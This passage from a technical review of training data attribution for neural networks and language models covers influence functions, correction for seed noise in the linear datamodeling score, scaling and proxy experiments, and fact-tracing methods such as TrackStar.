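Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a change in the whole distribution of outcomes. They call this distributional attribution and propose three ways to measure the change:

- mean influence, the change in the average query value
- variance influence, the change in its variance between seeds
- Wasserstein influence, the distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other

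For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the Wasserstein distance they use is √((m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²). Suppose the query has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the model trains on all the data.

| Example removed | New mean | New standard deviation | Change in mean | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

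A has five times as much mean influence as B but half as much Wasserstein influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same mismatch when they fitted networks to a curve through a few dozen points. Removing the 30th point shifted the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing the 31st shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, so a ranking by average effect would have missed that point's importance.

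To measure how far the rankings differ, they also retrained on 20 random subsets of the concrete data and 20 of MNIST, each missing a tenth of the examples. They compared the top 10 per cent of each ranking, which is only two subsets. Rankings by mean and Wasserstein influence shared about half of their top subsets. Rankings by mean and variance influence shared 8 per cent on the concrete data and 11 per cent on MNIST, close to the 10 per cent expected from unrelated rankings. An accurate estimate of an example's average effect may therefore be almost no help in predicting how it affects the consistency of training.

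Panda and colleagues reduce the comparison to one number, how easily one could tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. Measuring this directly would take hundreds of runs, so they estimate it from one. At 100 checkpoints in that run, they compare the query's gradient similarity to batches that contain the example with its similarity to batches that don't.

The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, after slanted instructions about Joe Biden and abortion were added to its fine-tuning data. The method placed more than 60 per cent of the Biden instructions in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44 per cent for a method that averages gradient cosines. Its scores also varied less over three seeds. But variation between checkpoints of one run is not the same as variation between seeds, and neither result shows whether the scores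 predict the outcome of retraining.

### Influence functions as a limit of unrolling

The usual derivation of the influence formula assumes that training reaches a unique minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the formula also arises as a limit of unrolling, even if the loss is nonconvex and has many minima. Let r be the derivative of the weights as one example's weight is reduced. Each step of stochastic gradient descent changes it to

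rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ + ηₜgₜ,

where ηₜ is the learning rate, Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss, and gₜ is the example's contribution to the batch gradient, which is zero if the batch doesn't contain it. The term ηₜgₜ is the push from giving the example less weight in this step, while I − ηₜHₜ carries earlier pushes forward.

Once the weights have settled near a minimum, the average values of H and g barely change. The derivative r then stops changing when Hr = g, which gives the influence formula r = H⁻¹g. In one dimension with curvature 0.5, gradient 1 and learning rate 0.1, r rises from 0 to 0.8 after ten steps and 1.99 after 100, approaching its limit of 1/0.5 = 2. The argument uses only the curvature around the minimum that this run found, so a run that settles at a different minimum can have different influence scores.

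The theorem replaces convexity with other assumptions:

- The gradients and second derivatives are bounded and vary smoothly.
- The learning rate shrinks, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, while the sum of its squares is finite. A rate of 1/t at step t qualifies.
- The weights and r stay bounded.
- The run ends at a local minimum, and gradient descent from nearby points converges quickly enough.
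- At the minimum, the example's gradient has no component in directions where the training loss is flat.
- Curvatures at the minima are either zero or above some fixed positive value.

If the run approaches a saddle point instead, r can grow without limit. At a minimum with flat directions, the Hessian has no inverse, so the theorem uses a pseudoinverse, which leaves those directions out. The true derivative can have a component in those directions that depends on the run's history. On the concrete data, the query gradient had almost no component in the flat directions, so ignoring them did little harm. The correlation between unrolling and influence functions reached 0.9 late in training.

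The result is less reassuring for language models. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent run for infinitely many steps, whereas developers train language models for a fixed number of steps, usually with Adam. The theorem also uses the exact Hessian rather than EK-FAC. Most importantly, it shows that two derivatives agree, not that either one predicts the effect of completely removing an example.

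The theorem suggests a way to predict a distribution without retraining. A researcher can train several models with different seeds, shift the weights of each by r/N, where N is the number of training examples, and treat the results as approximate samples of models trained without the example. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions in this way to find images whose removal reduced the variance between runs, and retraining confirmed the reduction. But when they tested how well different methods ranked random subsets by their influence on variance, only exact unrolling did well.

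### Correcting LDS for seed noise

When experimenters compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS) with only a few seeds per subset, the remaining noise lowers it. Vary and colleagues worked out by how much. Let σ_F² be the variance of the true average outcome between subsets, and σ_ε² the variance between seeds on the same subset. Averaging R independent runs leaves a noise variance of σ_ε²/R. The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the outcomes unchanged but increases the variance of the outcomes. With λ = σ_ε²/σ_F²,

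measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

They estimated λ from 28,000 retrained models, each trained on a random half of its dataset. The table gives the median λ over queries and the correlation an experimenter would measure if the true correlation were 0.50.

| Model and data | Median λ | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
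| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, a perfect prediction of the average outcome across seeds would have a measured correlation of 0.48 if each subset were trained once, and 0.77 if each were trained five times. A low score is therefore weak evidence against an estimator unless the experimenter has accounted for the noise from random seeds.

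BERT and GPT-2 started every run from the same pretrained weights, whereas ResNet-9 trained from scratch. For GPT-2, the seed changed only the data order and dropout. The low λ for the two language models therefore does not mean that pretraining is insensitive to the seed.

λ also depends on how much data the experimenter removes. If examples have additive effects and the seed noise stays the same, σ_F² is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction removed. It is 0.25 for half the data and 0.0099 for 1 per cent, so λ would be about 25 times as large in the smaller removal test. For CIFAR-10 it would rise to about 87, and a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.12 with five runs per subset. This is why tests of small removals benefit so much from fixed randomness, as in the MAGIC experiments.

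The correction needs at least two runs per subset:

1. Compute the variance between runs on each subset and average it over subsets. This estimates σ_ε².
2. Average the runs on each subset and compute the variance of these averages between subsets.
3. Subtract σ_ε²/R from that variance to get σ_F².
4. Recompute the correlation using σ_F² as the variance of the outcomes.

With λ = 3.43, two runs per subset, and units in which σ_F² is 1, the averages have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, and a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.30. Subtracting the noise variance of 1.715 and recomputing the correlation gives 0.50 again. With real data both variances are estimates, so the corrected score still has sampling error, but the noise no longer biases it towards zero.

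Correcting for noise also reduces the amount of retraining needed. An experimenter who relies on averaging has to divide a fixed number of runs between more seeds and more subsets. Vary and colleagues derive error bounds under which halving the error takes about eight times as many runs with averaging, but four times as many with the correction. They could also reproduce a conventional five-seed score from two seeds per subset, with between a fifth and a half of the retraining.

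The formula applies to Pearson correlations, while LDS is a Spearman correlation. Vary and colleagues convert Pearson to Spearman with (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), which turns 0.50 into 0.48. The conversion assumes that predictions and outcomes are jointly normal. This was not quite true for BERT and GPT-2, but the average error was below 0.006 in all 220 settings they tried.

### Averaging the estimates

Ensembling, or averaging the scores from E models, reduces the noise in the estimates. The resulting correlation is approximately proportional to 1/√(1 + c/E), where c is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in one model's predictions.

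An experimenter can estimate c from the differences between a few models' predictions and then forecast the score of a larger ensemble. If c is 1 and averaging two models gives a correlation of 0.40, averaging ten should give 0.40 × √(1.5/1.1) = 0.47, and the correlation would not exceed 0.49 however many models were averaged. Vary and colleagues found that forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured score, although single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10 was noisier and needed five models.

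Averaging retrained outcomes only makes the test more accurate, while averaging estimates gives a better prediction of the average outcome. The limit of 0.49 in the example comes from errors that all the models share.

Published scores therefore depend on the protocol as well as the estimator. For example, two estimators might have true correlations of 0.45 and 0.40 on CIFAR-10. Testing the better one with five runs per subset and the worse one with 20 would give measured correlations of 0.35 and 0.37, which reverses their order. Testing both on the same retrained models largely avoids this problem, because the noise lowers both scores for a given query by the same factor.

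Using few subsets also lowers the expected Spearman correlation. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, the reduction is 0.04 with ten subsets and 0.004 with a hundred.

Together, such choices can substantially change EK-FAC's score on GPT-2 and WikiText. Vary and colleagues report an LDS of 0.464, using scores averaged over ten models to predict five-seed averages after removing half the data. The Bergson comparison, which followed the single-run settings of Ilyas and Engstrom, gave 0.257. The two groups used EK-FAC to predict different things, so the difference is not evidence that either implemented it badly.

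### This model or models trained this way

Average effects are usually enough for a developer choosing data for the next model. But if a dataset might cause a rare, serious failure, the developer also needs the distribution of outcomes, because a failure in one run out of 20 barely changes the mean.

Averaging scores over other models removes noise, but it also removes whatever was peculiar to the deployed model. This matters when an investigator asks why that model gave a dangerous answer, because the answer may have depended on those peculiarities. In the opening table, for example, the average effect of +0.1 has the wrong sign for seed 3. Scores from a single run are not a reliable substitute for scores from other runs either, since Lee and colleagues found that accurate rankings of text blocks from one run did not carry over to others.

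Testing a claim about the deployed model therefore requires a single-run removal test. If the developer did not record the starting weights and data order, retraining can show only what usually happens to models trained the same way.

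## The same removal test on models of 124 million, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published results from the single-run removal test on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B. They used the same procedure for all three models, so their results are the most direct evidence available on how fidelity changes with size.

Each model started from its released weights and trained for 16 AdamW updates on 512 short sequences from Wikipedia articles. The learning rate rose to 0.00001 over the first tenth of the run and then fell. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured changes in loss over 50 single removals, averaged over 64 queries.

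| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | out of memory | out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | out of memory | out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | out of disk space |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 coordinates per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, 512 coordinates per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| EK-FAC, projected gradients | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
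| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

The reduced versions of AdamW-influence average the scores from ten random selections of coordinates. Projected EK-FAC shrinks each layer's inputs and output gradients to 64 numbers each, as LoGra does.

Every method tested on both GPT-2 and Qwen was less accurate on Qwen, but accuracy did not fall steadily with size. The accuracy of full EK-FAC fell by 0.23 between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and by only another 0.03 at 7 billion. AdamW-influence with 8,192 coordinates barely changed between the two larger models, and TrackStar improved slightly. SOURCE did better than EK-FAC on GPT-2 but had the lowest correlation of any method on Qwen. Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

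They also ran the EK-FAC implementation from the *Bergson* library, which scored 0.681 on GPT-2 and 0.432 on Qwen. These figures are close to those in the table, so the decline is unlikely to be a software error.

### Time and memory

Each method ran on one GPU with 183 gigabytes of memory and could use 256 gigabytes of RAM and a terabyte of disk. The table gives the peak GPU memory and the time to score all 64 queries, not counting the training run.

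| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 coordinates | 28 s, 8 GB | 103 s, 49 GB | 170 s, 138 GB |
| EK-FAC, projected gradients | 15 s, 8 GB | 50 s, 47 GB | 126 s, 40 GB |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 17 s, 30 GB | 447 s, 96 GB | 3,444 s, 139 GB |
| TrackStar | 34 s, 8 GB | 289 s, 47 GB | 368 s, 56 GB |
| SOURCE | 846 s, 13 GB | 28,026 s, 64 GB | – |
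| MAGIC | 1,265 s, 24 GB | – | – |

OLMo has about 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but full EK-FAC took about 200 times as long. One reason is that the GPU could process all 64 queries together for GPT-2 but only four at a time for OLMo.

On OLMo, AdamW-influence with 8,192 coordinates was 20 times faster than full EK-FAC and much more accurate. But it needs a record of the training run, including the optimiser's running averages, while EK-FAC needs only the final weights and the training texts. Among the methods that work from a single trained model, the highest correlation on OLMo was 0.402.

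### How much of the decline comes from size

Besides differing in size, the three models come from different developers, who pretrained them on different data. Each model also used its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so the 512 sequences contained different text for each model. The fall between GPT-2 and Qwen could reflect any of these differences.

Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. With 50 removals and a true correlation of 0.4, the correlation for one query has a standard error of about 0.13. Averaging over 64 queries reduces this error, but less than it would with independent queries, because all 64 share the same 50 removals. Liu and colleagues used one seed per model and reported no error bars. EK-FAC's drop from 0.434 to 0.402 and TrackStar's rise from 0.332 to 0.374 could both be noise. Comparisons between methods on one model are more reliable,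 since every method predicts the same measured changes.

The shared learning rate is another problem, because a rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one. In tests by Deng and colleagues, AdamW-influence became inaccurate on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at a learning rate lower than every rate at which it worked well on GPT-2. It would be fairer to choose each model's rate so that every model's outputs change by a similar amount, or to test each model at several rates.

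The highest correlation a first-order method can reach may also differ between models. MAGIC and full AdamW-influence follow the training run closely, but both reached only about 0.84 on GPT-2. The remaining error probably comes from rounding and from curvature in the response to a removal. Neither method fitted in memory for the larger models, so nobody knows whether the limit there is also about 0.84 or much lower. If it is lower, part of EK-FAC's decline comes from the test itself.

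Compression accounts for some of the decline in the reduced methods. Ten selections of 8,192 coordinates cover 3.5 per cent of the weights in one of GPT-2's larger layers (768 by 3,072), but only 0.6 per cent in the corresponding Qwen layer (1,536 by 8,960). If this loss matters, keeping more coordinates should help larger models more, and it did. Going from 512 to 8,192 coordinates raised the correlation by 0.08 on GPT-2, 0.11 on Qwen and 0.20 on OLMo. Projection did not reduce EK-FAC's correlation on GPT-2 but lowered it by 0.10 on OLMo. However, compression cannot explain the whole decline, because full EK-FAC uses uncompressed gradients and its correlation still fell by 0.23 between GPT-2 and Qwen.

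The test also covers only a brief continuation of training. The 512 sequences contain about 65,000 tokens, while developers pretrain models of this size on trillions of tokens. A correlation of 0.4 for the effects of sequences seen in the last 16 updates gives little reason to expect a similar correlation for documents seen early in pretraining.

### Two different results for EK-FAC on GPT-2

EK-FAC scored 0.66 on GPT-2 in this test but 0.26 in the *Bergson* comparison. Liu and colleagues retrained GPT-2 after removing one sequence from a run of 16 updates, while *Bergson* retrained it after removing random groups of sequences from a run of 288 updates.

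MAGIC scored higher on the second test than on the first (0.983 compared with 0.833), while EK-FAC, SOURCE and TrackStar scored lower, so the second test wasn't simply noisier. Removing a group changes the loss by more than removing one sequence, so rounding errors matter less. *Bergson* also used a larger constant in Adam's square root, which makes the effect of a removal closer to linear. Both changes help a method that already follows the training run accurately.

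The other methods probably did worse because the run was longer. EK-FAC uses only the final weights, and SOURCE treats whole segments of training as uniform. These simplifications do less harm over 16 small updates, when the model hardly changes, than over 288.

Removing examples in groups should not by itself hurt EK-FAC's results. If the effects of removals add up, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual total effects over random groups of equal size is the same as the correlation for single examples. The Spearman correlation can still differ, because for single removals it depends only on how the scores rank, whereas a few very large scores can dominate a group's total.

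How well EK-FAC works on GPT-2 therefore depends on the training run and the removal. The figure of 0.66 applies to a short update to an existing model, and 0.26 applies to a longer fine-tuning run.

### Scoring at 110 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues also measured how fast their library could score texts with Qwen models of up to 110 billion parameters. Using four GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each, projected EK-FAC processed 84 sequences of 512 tokens per second with the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second with the 110-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, scoring a billion tokens would take about four days and a trillion tokens about 11 years. On the same hardware, three other libraries could not run EK-FAC on models larger than 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, respectively.

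No one has compared the scores at 110 billion parameters, or those in the 52-billion-parameter study of influence functions, with retraining. The method used at 110 billion is the version of EK-FAC that lost the most accuracy between GPT-2 and OLMo, falling from 0.699 to 0.303. It always keeps 4,096 numbers per layer, which is one for every 576 weights in GPT-2's larger layers but one for every 98,000 in the largest layers of the 110-billion-parameter model.

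The removal test would be feasible at this size, since it needs only 51 runs of 16 updates. The main obstacle is memory. In 32-bit arithmetic, the weights, gradients and optimiser averages take up 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1.8 terabytes for 110 billion parameters, so the test would need at least ten of the GPUs that Liu and colleagues used for the smaller models.

### Four sizes from one model family

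*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by testing four models of the same design, all pretrained on the same collection of texts. The smallest had 286 million parameters and trained on 2.7 billion tokens, and the largest had 1.38 billion parameters and trained on 18.2 billion tokens. *STRIDE* computed the LDS from 256 subsets of the training data and 500 queries.

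| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Word-matching search | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Text-embedding similarity | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |

For each subset of the training data, STRIDE learns a small adjustment to the model's activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. It then applies each adjustment as the model processes the query, and looks for a small set of training examples that would explain the changes in loss. It doesn't use gradients with respect to the model's weights.

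No method became clearly less accurate as the models grew, but LoGra was inaccurate even on the smallest model, where it did only slightly better than comparing text embeddings, which ignores the model. The paper describes LoGra as too slow to finish at 1.38 billion parameters, so its figure for that size is doubtful. The largest model was less than 5 times the size of the smallest, compared with 56 times in the removal test. These results don't rule out a decline in larger models, but they suggest that tracing a model's behavior to its pretraining data is hard even in small models.

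### Using a small model in place of a large one

A developer who lacks the compute to score texts with a large model might use a small one instead. This works only if the same change in training data affects both models in similar ways.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this by training language models on ten collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and scientific articles. The largest model had 760 million parameters, and the smaller ones, called proxies, had as few as about 40 million. They measured every model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the collections that gave a proxy a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss.

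The proxies' losses generally agreed closely with the large model's, even for a proxy with 57 million parameters that used 175 times less computation to train. Some proxies predicted the large model's losses well on tasks where their own answers were no better than guesses. The smallest proxy, which used 370 times less computation, still matched the large model's losses on four of the test sets but predicted them poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. On SQuAD, agreement was also weaker for individual questions than for the average.

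These experiments changed the whole training set. Replacing Wikipedia with computer code has a much larger effect than removing one article, so agreement on the effects of swapping whole collections does not imply agreement on the effects of removing single documents.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution directly only on images. They computed TRAK scores with narrow versions of an image network and used them to predict how the widest version would respond to retraining on random subsets. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even for proxies a thousand times smaller. The small network's scores were therefore almost as good as the large network's own, but neither set was accurate. They note that a better estimator could change the trade-off, because a proxy would then have more accuracy to lose.

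They also used proxies to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model. Selecting data with any of the proxies worked better than random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter of the large model's training compute. Proxies also save less computation than the difference in training compute suggests, because most of the computation goes into gradients for the 80 million candidate texts. Training a 125-million-parameter proxy takes 34 times less computation than training the large model, but the whole procedure takes only about six times less.

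### When small models rank datasets differently

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found much worse agreement under ordinary training settings. The study compared 23 ways of preparing a pretraining dataset, using GPT-2 as the proxy and a 1-billion-parameter model as the target, and tuned the target's settings separately for each dataset. At a standard learning rate of 0.0003, the two models often ranked the datasets very differently. Training the proxy with a tiny learning rate raised the rank correlation above 0.95.

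They explain this with a second-order approximation. One step with learning rate η on data with gradient g changes the validation loss by about

−η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg,

where v is the gradient of the validation loss and H is its Hessian. Suppose two datasets have the following values.

| Dataset | v · g | gᵀHg | Change at η = 0.01 | Change at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 | −0.0185 | −0.05 |
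| B | 1.5 | 5 | −0.0148 | −0.125 |

Dataset A is better at the low learning rate because its gradient aligns better with the validation gradient, but B is better at the high rate, where the curvature term matters more. A proxy can therefore rank datasets wrongly even for a model of its own size. Wang, Wu and colleagues saw this when a small change in GPT-2's learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset, one with more duplicates removed.

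The conflict with Khaddaj and colleagues may be partly due to how much the compared datasets differed from each other. Wikipedia and computer code are so different that their ranking for a given task will be the same for most models. Two filtered versions of one web crawl are much more alike, so a change in model size or learning rate can more easily reverse their order.

### Building a proxy from the large model

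The proxy does not have to be a separately trained model. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, compress the target model itself, using a method called IProX. It replaces each weight matrix W with a simpler matrix Ŵ, the product of two thin ones, chosen to minimise

‖S^(1/2) (W − Ŵ) A^(1/2)‖²,

where A and S are the averages of inputs and output gradients that K-FAC uses. This penalises errors most where they would change the loss most. IProX then trains the proxy briefly so that its gradients and outputs resemble the target's.

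The weighting matters because a compressed model can keep its accuracy and still give different influence scores. When Chen, Qi and colleagues compressed a small network in the ordinary way, without A and S, its loss stayed fairly stable while its influence rankings quickly diverged from the original's.

The test of IProX scored a set of instructions with gradient products, fine-tuned the target model on the highest-scoring 5 per cent, and averaged its results on three benchmarks. The table compares the target model's own selection with the selections made by a smaller model from the same family and by the smallest IProX proxy.

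| Target | Selected by the target | Smaller family model | Smallest IProX proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) |

IProX did better than the smaller model from the same family in all four cases, although its proxy was the larger of the two in three of them. For Llama3.2-3B, scoring took about 90 minutes with the target model and 43 to 51 minutes with IProX, including building the proxy.

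For Gemma, data selected with the proxy led to better benchmark scores than data selected with the target. This is good for data selection, but it means that benchmark scores can't measure how closely a proxy reproduces the target's influence scores. A proxy that reproduced them exactly would select the same examples as the target and get the same benchmark result.

Other experiments suggest that a similar architecture matters more than a similar size. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that proxies of a different size remained effective when their architecture resembled the target's, but could do much worse when it did not. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used a 1-billion-parameter model's rankings to choose which training examples to rewrite for three other models. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with each model's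 own ranking. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that scores transfer between models, but not equally well in both directions.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, whose rankings of text blocks did not carry over even between runs of the same model. But most proxy experiments measure the combined effect of thousands of examples, which is likely to be more stable than the effect of one. A small model may therefore be a good guide to which kinds of text help a large one, but may not reliably show which document caused a particular answer.

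A direct test would remove the same documents from the training of a small and a large language model and correlate the measured changes in loss. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test, with 50 removals from each of three models, but the models used different tokenizers, so the removed text differed between them. Repeating the experiment with identical passages would show how well GPT-2's response to a removal predicts OLMo's, without relying on any attribution method.

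## Finding the pretraining documents behind a fact or a grammatical rule

Developers usually pretrain a large language model only once, so they can't check an attribution score by pretraining again without the document. Instead, researchers often check whether the top-ranked documents state the fact the model produced. The *Bergson* library includes a test of this kind, described as a proxy, for models too large to retrain many times.

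A document that states a fact can have no effect on a model's answer if many other pages state the same fact. The answer can also depend on documents that contain only related information. When an 8-billion-parameter model correctly gave Dutch as the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the passage that the TrackStar estimator ranked highest said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess, but did not mention his language. Deleting that passage could change the answer if few other pages mention him.

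### Tracing facts with TrackStar

Chang and colleagues, who presented TrackStar at the ICLR conference in 2025, measured both whether a text states a fact and whether it affects the model. They used 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in. Their largest model was trained for two passes over C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and correctly answered 32 per cent of questions about a larger set of such facts.

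They searched two collections for each fact. One contained 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, an average of 2.5 of which stated the fact. The other was C4 itself. Nobody had labelled its passages, so a separate language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. A manual check of 200 passages found that the model had misjudged 13 per cent of those it accepted and 11 per cent of those it rejected.

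TrackStar was compared with two methods that use no information about the model being explained. One is BM25, a standard word-matching search that, like TF-IDF, gives rare words more weight. The other is a text-embedding model, which compares meanings rather than words.

They introduced the tail-patch test to measure effects on the model. The test trains the finished model for one step on a single retrieved text and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The table gives the average change over the top ten texts, in percentage points, and the share of facts that at least one of those ten texts stated.

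| Ranking method | Fact stated in top ten, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | Fact stated in top ten, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | +0.41 | 85% | +0.83 |
| Text embeddings | 79% | +0.31 | 83% | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | – | – | 2% | +0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 41% | +0.71 | 39% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 50% | +0.90 | 52% | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's texts raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as training on BM25's. TrackStar's texts even raised it more than the Wikipedia sentences already known to state the fact, which raised it by only 0.52 points. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the questions two other ways.

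### What one more training step can measure

The tail-patch test favours gradient methods because it measures the effect of one small training step, which is nearly what those methods estimate. It also measures how much the finished model can still learn from a text, not how much it learned from that text earlier. Once a model has learned a fact well, it learns little more from a sentence stating that fact.

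The results fit this explanation. For facts the model already answered correctly, TrackStar's texts raised the probability 2.2 times as much as the sentences stating the fact (0.69 points vs. 0.32). For facts it got wrong, the ratio was only 1.3 (1.42 vs. 1.10). Some of TrackStar's advantage may therefore come from avoiding texts whose content the model has already learned, and those could be the texts it learned the fact from.

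Gradient dot products should be the best predictor of a small step's effect, but they performed worst on C4. Chang and colleagues found that dot products often retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large gradients, and concluded that normalisation removes noise. Another possible explanation is that they trained with Adafactor, which normally limits the length of each step. A passage with a very large gradient may therefore move the model no further than one with a moderate gradient, in which case the cosine would be the better predictor.

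Many of TrackStar's top passages matched part of the fact. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40 per cent of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40 per cent contained at least part of one name. For the question "Whom is Disneyland named after?", the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which could have taught the model how such sentences usually end. For "Where was Cadillac founded?", the top passage advertised a podcast about comics, which is probably an error. Finding out how many of the less obvious matches are also errors would require removing such passages and retraining the model.

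TrackStar ranked sentences that state the fact higher for larger models and later in training. Chang and colleagues suggest that better models rely more on texts that state facts outright. This is plausible, but the trend is only in how the texts rank, and less noisy gradients could also produce it.

### Removing a property before training

For a stronger test, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, and removed every training sentence that a filter identified as having it. They trained one small GPT-2-type model on the full data and another on the filtered data, then kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these queries, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

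The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four properties were grammatical:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"
- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself"
- words that need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore"
- wh-islands, which limit how English forms questions

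The fifth property was a fact linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. Here the filter removed sentences containing both names, and also sentences containing just one of them if that name was not too common.

They ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the results for the largest model of each kind. The last column is the highest share that gradient similarity, TrackStar or K-FAC reached.

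| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Words that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and open-licence text | 18.8% | 15.1% | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% |

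K-FAC did best on all four grammatical rules, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. The methods were best at retrieving quantifier sentences, but filtering out those sentences had the smallest effect of any grammatical filter. Successful retrieval therefore does not mean that the sentences were especially important to the model. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some quantifier sentences.

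The results for facts are harder to interpret because each pair of models used a single seed. The two models started from the same weights but saw their data in different orders. On Wikipedia, 261 facts went from right to wrong after filtering. But accuracy on the 3,221 facts tested fell by only 3.2 points, or about 103 facts, so about 158 others must have gone from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, a model that no longer favors Warsaw could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Seed noise could also change answers in both directions. If noise caused all the gains and an equal number of losses, it would account for about 158 of the 261 losses. The removed sentences would then be the wrong target for many of the queries, and even a perfect method would score badly.

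Most of the remaining top-ranked sentences were related to the query. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help the model connect the pronoun to the boy. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19 per cent of the top ten sentences for a fact contained both of its names and 66 per cent contained only one. About 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", because normalising the gradient gives one name more weight in a very short text.

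The test also doesn't measure how a method orders the sentences that share the property. With 16 queries per rule, compressed and uncompressed versions of the K-FAC family ranked these sentences quite differently, with correlations as low as 0.20. Yet the share of relevant sentences in the uncompressed version's top ten was never more than 6 points below the best result. A developer could therefore use either version to find sentences about reflexives, but this test would not show which of those sentences mattered most.

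BM25 found the documents for reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on everything else. It did poorly on facts partly because each document's score was the difference between its scores for a correct and an incorrect sentence. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves a search for "France". BM25 improved considerably when Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct sentence.

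### Repetition, distractors and confident tokens

Published comparisons disagree on whether BM25 beats influence estimates at finding the documents behind a fact, but they use different texts, questions and models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, varied one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from documents they had written. Some facts assigned a fixed output to a made-up function, and others were rules for sending objects to queues, such as stalled vehicles to a queue called Birch.

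They varied how many documents taught each fact, how many facts there were, and whether the data included distractors, which used the same wording as the question but described an irrelevant function. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured how many of those documents ranked in the top N.

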